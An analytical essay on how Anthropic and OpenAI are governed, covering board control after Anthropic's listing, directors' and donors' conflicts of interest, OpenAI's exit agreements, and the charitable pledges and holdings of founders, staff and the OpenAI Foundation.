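Anthropic refused to lift its limits on use, at considerable risk to its business, months before a listing that depended on investors' confidence. Amodei announced and defended the decision. The trustees may have supported him, and some knew a good deal about national security, but no public source shows that they took part. The founders could have refused in the same way without a trust.

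When Anthropic dropped a central safety promise and when it defied the Pentagon, the visible decisions came from the company's leaders. The trust's public silence is weak evidence about its role, since it works in private and was never meant to handle everyday business, but neither of these was an everyday decision. The record so far supports relying on the founders somewhat more than on the trust.

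### What the listing changes

The listing strengthened the founders' position as much as it exposed them to new pressure. Before the listing, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. None of the five classes in the prospectus reserves a seat for outside investors. The founders, with 50.1% of the vote, now decide all three seats that the trust doesn't fill, so investors have lost the guaranteed seat Anthropic gave them in 2023.

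Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. This status exempts Anthropic from some of the exchange's usual rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating and governance committee. The trust's power over the board has therefore helped her influence who becomes a director.

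In return, the public gets more information, because a listed company must report its finances every quarter and tell investors about serious risks. If Anthropic falsely claimed in those reports to have tested a model thoroughly, stockholders who lost money could sue for securities fraud, which is usually easier than proving that directors balanced three interests badly. Those lawsuits penalise lying about safety, although they protect investors rather than people harmed by a model.

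Anthropic also now has a share price, which employees and journalists can check at any moment. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a missed revenue target. A private company can miss a target without most people finding out, but directors of a listed company who vote for a delay may read the next morning how many billions of dollars it cost.

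Few investors seem to have thought much about this. Underwood took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and he told DT Next that only a few of their questions were about governance. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long criticised founders' voting control that exceeds their financial stake. Yet buyers valued the company at well over a trillion dollars, about 30 times as much as Veeva Systems, the next largest listed PBC. Either they trust the founders' judgment, or they don't expect the mission to cost them much.

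### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

TIME's 2024 article *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, during OpenAI's crisis whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He recalled telling them that it couldn't. He is more clearly right now than he was then, because the founders have since gained a say over the deciding board seat. But Anthropic's structure avoids such a crisis partly by giving up most of the overseers' power to dismiss the chief executive, which OpenAI's board tried to use.

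| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The trust elects three alone and a fourth with a board committee's agreement; the founders' vote decides the other three | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who can override the overseer | The founders with the employees' support; large majorities of stockholders under the 2023 design | Other stockholders can remove a few directors with two-thirds of the vote, but the Foundation picks the replacements |
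| Overlap between overseer and company | Trustees are separate from the board | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
| Who can enforce the overseer's duty | The company and some long-term stockholders | The attorneys general of two states |
| What is public | The charter and the prospectus, but not the trust agreement as of October 2026 | The agreement with California, but not the contract that defines safety decisions |

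OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Anthropic is, but a nonprofit foundation also oversees it. The foundation can stop a release through its Safety and Security Committee, while Anthropic's trust has no such power of its own. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) therefore gets the comparison backwards when it calls Anthropic's PBC status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation.

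On paper, OpenAI's overseer is stronger than Anthropic's. It can replace every director, and Altman has no special share that would let him resist. But its members also run the company they oversee, so their loyalties are divided. Anthropic's trustees are more independent because they don't run the company, but they can be sure of only three of seven votes, which is short of a majority.

Anthropic is better protected against a revolt by investors or a hostile bidder, and probably against the kind of staff revolt that brought Altman back, since the founders already lead the staff. It is much less protected against a mistake the founders make together. Nobody outside the company has a legal right to step in on the public's behalf, as Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings did at OpenAI. If four of the seven founders became convinced that Anthropic had to win the race almost regardless of the consequences,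 the trust could object, replace its own three directors and hope to persuade the seventh director.

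## Conflicts of interest, and how much of the money reaches the public

The people who control OpenAI and Anthropic have fortunes, investments and friendships that could affect how they use their power. A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that could sway someone's judgment, but having one doesn't prove that it did. Proof would require evidence such as an email giving the real reason for a decision, or a deal on worse terms for the organization than it would have accepted from a stranger.

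The law often acts without such proof. A judge who owns shares in a defendant has to step aside, however honest she is. Delaware law is less strict with company directors. A deal in which a director has a stake can stand if directors without a stake approve it knowing the facts, or if its terms are fair.

Conflicts of interest can affect decisions on average even when nobody can prove it in a particular case. Andreas Lundh and colleagues found in a 2017 review that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely to report favourable results, though most of the researchers presumably thought they were being objective.

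### The founders' investments and shares

Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. But according to *Not For Private Gain*, he has stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* reports that documents about such investments came out during the Musk trial.

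The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, and that Altman was staying out of the talks. In January 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had built a model to help Retro redesign proteins. OpenAI said Altman was not directly involved in that work either.

This kind of conflict is worse when the chief executive owns no stake in OpenAI. Suppose a laboratory's chief executive owns a tenth of a supplier and none of the laboratory, and the laboratory overpays the supplier by $1 billion. He gains about $100 million and loses nothing. If he owned a tenth of both companies, his gain and loss would roughly cancel out.

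Nobody has shown that OpenAI overpaid Helion or Retro. The standard remedy for a conflict of interest is to stay out of the negotiations, but this works less well for a chief executive like Sam Altman than for an ordinary director, because the people who negotiate in his place still report to him. It also depends on the board knowing what he owns, and Helen Toner says he didn't tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

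Greg Brockman's conflict is more ordinary, since he owns shares in OpenAI itself. In 2017 he asked in his private journal what would take him to $1 billion. At the March 2026 valuation, a 0.12% stake would be enough. In November 2017 he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the journal selectively, and that Brockman was considering whether to vote Musk off the board, which never happened.

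Brockman's journal is unusually good evidence because he wrote it for himself. It shows that money was among his motives while he helped choose OpenAI's legal form. It doesn't show that he would have chosen differently without that motive, because he also believed the work would cost billions, and a well-funded nonprofit was his second choice.

Tax law forbids a charity from operating for the private benefit of its insiders, though the charity may pay them reasonable compensation. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI listed a $10 million loan from Altman among its assets and said it planned no commercial products or joint ventures with companies. Nonprofit experts generally agree that OpenAI has gone to great lengths to comply with the rules since then, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, an Associated Press report.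 Some still wonder whether anyone benefits privately from OpenAI's work.

Musk also had a conflict of interest when he sued, because he had founded a competitor, xAI, the year before. According to Invezz, he wanted roughly $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, and he wanted Altman removed. Asking for the money to go to charity is a fair answer to the charge of greed, but xAI would still have gained from a court order that weakened OpenAI.

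Musk's interests had conflicted before. The trial documents show that he tried to recruit important OpenAI researchers for his own ventures, and one of them, Andrej Karpathy, left for Tesla in June 2017 while Musk was still on OpenAI's board. When Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI said this would avoid a future conflict as Tesla did more work on AI. His accusations could still be true even if they served his interests as a competitor, and the jury decided only that he had sued too late.

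Anthropic's seven co-founders have by far the largest documented stake. The Paypers (2026) puts it at about 10% of the company, or roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Their 1.7 billion shares at $83 each come to slightly less, about $141 billion. They have promised to give away 80%, which at that value would leave them with about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average.

If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, the founders would lose about $2.8 billion of the money they plan to keep, and the charities they plan to support would lose about $11.3 billion. A founder who doesn't care about having more personal wealth may still find the loss to charity hard to accept. But the founders refused to lift their limits on military use even when refusing seemed likely to cost them a great deal, so the value of their shares doesn't settle every decision.

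### Directors with ties to the business

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, banks that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time were tied to OpenAI's business or its market.

| Director | Tie |
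|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI, with stakes in its partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, a customer |

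Paul Christiano's arrival in September made it six of 11, which is still a majority.

These ties create different incentives. A fund that owns data centres profits when AI companies expand quickly. A bank that buys from OpenAI wants lower prices, which OpenAI's investors don't, and an unreliable model could hurt the bank's own customers. But the bank may also want the next model soon, and its chief executive may not want a quarrel with an important supplier. OpenAI can fairly reply that so many large companies now buy its products that excluding customers would rule out many experienced executives.

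The 2025 agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but they let its board judge whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. If being independent only means not working for OpenAI, the company easily complies, because Altman is the only director who works there. It hasn't said which definition it uses.

The near-identical boards would create a conflict even if no director had outside ties, because the interests of the charity and the company sometimes differ. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing to it from their company budgets. The project fits the Foundation's stated priorities, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the charity may be paying for things the company would otherwise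 have bought.

OpenAI's offer of 5% of its shares to the US government could involve much more money. OpenAI hasn't said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. Not For Private Gain estimates that the March 2026 funding round may have reduced the Foundation's holding from 26% to 22.3%. On that estimate and at the March valuation, issuing new shares would cost the Foundation about $9.5 billion. If all the shares came from the Foundation, it would lose $42.6 billion and the other stockholders would lose nothing. Nine of the people who would decide this for the Foundation also have a duty to those other stockholders.

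### Donors who were also friends, relatives and investors

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. If paid in equal yearly parts, the grant would have supplied about 30% of the OpenAI nonprofit's revenue in 2017 and 20% in 2018. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

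Open Philanthropy also disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Four years later, the two Amodeis helped found Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board. He has since joined Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy could say in its defence that very few people worked on AI safety in 2017, so any knowledgeable donor would have known most of them. It disclosed more than most grantmakers would. Nobody has produced evidence that Karnofsky steered a decision at OpenAI towards his relatives' interests. But disclosure only warned outsiders about the conflict, and OpenAI still had a director whose household included two of its researchers.

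The same circle also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, worth $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Yet Tallinn has funded groups that want AI development to slow down, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause. He might therefore profit from the rapid development that he funds others to oppose. His donations to those groups are some evidence that the investment hasn't silenced him. Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of his stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he can't personally profit from that portion, but his philanthropy still benefits when Anthropic grows.

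FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, the year it collapsed. A jury later convicted him of fraud for misusing customers' money. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts FTX's stake at roughly 8% of Anthropic and reports that its estate sold shares to institutional investors for $884 million in 2024. The investment no longer creates a conflict, but it shows that a company can accept money from someone who professes high ideals without knowing where he got it. Bankman-Fried was also funding AI safety research at the time, so some researchers who might have judged Anthropic were taking grants from one of its largest investors.

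That dependence may soon become much stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch interviews suggesting that much of the money from Anthropic's employees will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism. Many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic could then depend on its share price for their salaries. They may still speak freely, especially if they have several donors, but an organisation that hopes for a grant has a reason to soften its criticism.

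Anthropic's trustees could face a similar problem. Vox's 2023 profile, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, described the company's future overseers as experts whose financial benefit from its success would be limited. The trustees own no shares, but several came from global health or effective altruist organisations, and charities in both fields hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. No public evidence shows that such a donation has influenced a trustee. Requiring trustees who run charities to disclose gifts to those charities from Anthropic's founders and employees would be a small burden.

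### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later protested at Anthropic's listing, refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He said the shares he was risking made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

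Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to the shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but he was still responsible for them. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would release them from the promise and let them keep their shares.

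For most of the conflicts above, we can only guess how money might affect someone's judgment. Here OpenAI wrote the connection into a contract, and each rise in its valuation increased the financial cost of honest criticism. The agreements also affected the board, which in 2023 relied on insiders to learn what managers weren't telling it. Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and it released the people who had signed them.

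### What the OpenAI Foundation has given away

Of the Foundation's $167 billion at the end of 2025, about $140.2 billion was equity in the company and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, according to the New York Times report quoted by Slashdot. The Foundation had started the year with about $14 million. OpenAI reported $2.6 million in grants for 2023 and $7.6 million for 2024 in its tax filings. Grants totaled about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it in community grants to 208 nonprofits, according to Observer (2026).

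In October 2025 the Foundation promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, without giving a date. In March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion over the next year. The table compares these sums with what the Foundation held at the end of 2025.

| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Pledge for the year from March 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
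| 5% of assets | $8.4 billion | 5% |
| Pledge without a date | $25 billion | 15% |

The Foundation's very low rate for 2025 isn't a fair measure, because the restructuring settled its stake only at the end of October. It gave away almost three times what it held in January. The rate for 2026 is a better guide. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. It therefore seems likely to keep its one-year promise, but at $1 billion a year, giving away the $25 billion would take until about 2051.

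Critics often compare this with the American tax rule that private foundations must generally spend about 5% of the average value of their investments each year on grants and related costs. They have until the end of the following year to do so. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. Legal scholar Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains how and why it still qualifies as one. Broadly, the tests concern where a charity's support comes from or what work it does, so becoming very rich doesn't by itself disqualify it.

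Public charities are also exempt from a rule that usually bars a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting stock, and requires them to sell any excess within a few years. Congress introduced ownership limits and minimum payouts for private foundations in 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of their companies while giving little to charity. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it would probably have to give up much of its control over OpenAI. Making it change its status could therefore weaken it as a check on the company, though it could still adopt the 5% payout rate voluntarily.

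The Foundation has a reasonable case for starting slowly. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and it can't freely sell its shares because the company isn't yet listed. Kumar Garg, who runs the grantmaker Renaissance Philanthropy, said of Anthropic's donors that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and the Foundation faces the same problem. A new grantmaker that tried to spend $8 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it.

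Not For Private Gain points out that this patience is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's leaders expect. Altman said in August that he thought the company would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the next few years matter this much, money spent on preparing for AI in 2035 may come too late.

Making grants is only part of the Foundation's job. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press in a report carried by WTOP News that an equally important question is whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders envisioned. *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* raises the concern that giving money away could distract the Foundation from its other job, acting as the company's moral compass. Even a billion dollars of valuable medical research would do little to make up for a disastrous model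 that the same directors should have stopped.

### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic isn't a charity, so its promises to the public take different forms, the largest of which is its co-founders' pledge. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price and describes it as 80% of their equity. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* describes it as 80% of their wealth, which would also include cash from any shares they had already sold.

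Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million, into a new Public Benefit Fund. UA.News values the fund at about $80 billion, based on a price of $95 a share. So far the fund has announced one commitment, $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, or about 0.25% of its value. It may later make large gifts to nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people.

Employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimates these contributions at about $23 billion from employees and $53 billion from the company. If they don't overlap with the founders' pledges, the total promised is nearly 18% of Anthropic's shares, close to the "roughly 20 percent" that the company says will serve the public good.

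| Promise | Approximate size | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | A public promise; no enforceable agreement or deadline is public |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic has set the shares aside but owns the fund and decides how to spend them |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Depends on employees following through |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion | The company reports an obligation and has reserved more than 550 million shares, but what it pays depends on employees' gifts |
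| OpenAI Foundation's assets | $167 billion | Already belong to a charity, with no required rate of spending |
| OpenAI Foundation's dated and undated pledges | $1 billion and $25 billion | Public promises, though approved grants may bind it to the recipients |

The Foundation's $167 billion is the most secure money in the table, although its timetable is the loosest. It has to serve a charitable purpose, and two attorneys general can act if the directors misuse it. The Anthropic fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. Anthropic has barred the fund from using its shares for political donations or lobbying, but no outsider can enforce the fund's purpose as an attorney general could for a charity. Anthropic had not settled the fund's governing rules when it announced the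 fund. Those rules could make the money much safer if they stopped future directors from taking it back for the business.

The founders have the least formal obligation. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to give, usually when a particular charity has a signed pledge or has relied on the promise, but when someone makes only a general promise to be generous, no particular charity can sue. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The founders have made their promise so publicly, though, that breaking it would be humiliating, and at least one of them planned to start giving within weeks of the listing. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so it's too early to judge them.

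Even after an owner gives shares away, the money may not reach anyone in need for years. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants. Donors can't take back a gift to such a fund, but federal law sets no deadline for passing it on.

### A charity that owns one company's shares

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in the company it is supposed to restrain. If its Safety and Security Committee delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $7 billion on its equity alone. That is seven times what it promised to grant in a year and about 170 times what it granted in 2025.

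This conflict differs from greed because the directors wouldn't keep the money. They could sincerely regard the delay as taking $7 billion from medical research. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its best recommended programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so $7 billion might save 1.4 million lives if it could all be spent that well. An ordinary investor has no argument for releasing a model early that sounds as altruistic.

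This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the delay would save more lives in expectation than the grants if it lowered the chance of killing all 8 billion people by more than about one in 5,700. That reduction is tiny compared with the extinction risks that some founders openly discuss. However, nobody could observe the lower risk, whereas the $7 billion would appear in the Foundation's accounts.

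Defenders can say that the same shares pay for nearly all the good the Foundation does. If it had sold its entire stake for $130 billion in October 2025, it would have missed the later gains, and the public would have received less of a boom that was going to happen anyway. Keeping the shares also avoids pushing down their price. These are good reasons to own some OpenAI shares, but they don't justify owning almost nothing else as well, since a crash could also wipe out the grants.

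The OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's product and also has to decide whether to stop it. Many other charities have their wealth concentrated in one company. The Lilly Endowment, one of the largest American private foundations, still has most of its money in shares of the drug company Eli Lilly, but a federal regulator decides whether Lilly's drugs are safe enough to sell.

Anthropic's trust avoids this problem because its special share has no claim on profits. The company's Public Benefit Fund does not avoid it, because the board may choose to give the fund another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the valuation rises by 50%. The first such grant could come at $124.50 a share, when the extra 2% would be worth about $42 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant for more shares has a similar effect. Both arrangements let the public share in great success, but they also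 make restraint look like a loss to the public.

The most direct remedy is for the Foundation to sell its shares gradually and invest the proceeds elsewhere. Selling 5% of its equity each year would raise about $7 billion at the end-of-2025 value. A stock market listing would make this easier, since Anthropic's raised $81.3 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). The directors should set the sale schedule in advance. Otherwise, they might be deciding on a safety delay in the same month they hope to sell at a good price.

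The Foundation could sell stock without losing control, because its right to appoint directors comes from the separate Class N shares. Selling would make it slightly easier for other stockholders to remove those directors. If all shares vote equally and the Foundation cut its holding from 26% to 10%, removing a director against its wishes would take about 74% of the other stockholders' votes, down from about 90%. That seems a fairly small loss of control for reducing its financial exposure by at least half.

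The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrasts OpenAI's arrangement with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. Adding independent directors would reduce conflicts of duty, since they would have no duty to OpenAI's other stockholders, but they would still be running a charity that gets poorer when OpenAI slows down. Christiano and Kolter are in that position now.

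The directors also need staff and lawyers independent of the company to check what a delay would cost and whether a deal such as the government's 5% stake is fair to the charity. OpenAI could go further and split the Foundation into two charities. One would own the ordinary shares and make grants, and the other would hold the Class N shares, oversee safety and have a fixed budget. The overseers could then delay a model without cutting their own charity's grants. The split would probably need the Foundation's consent and notice to the attorneys general, and nine of the 11 directors who would have to approve it also sit on the company's board.
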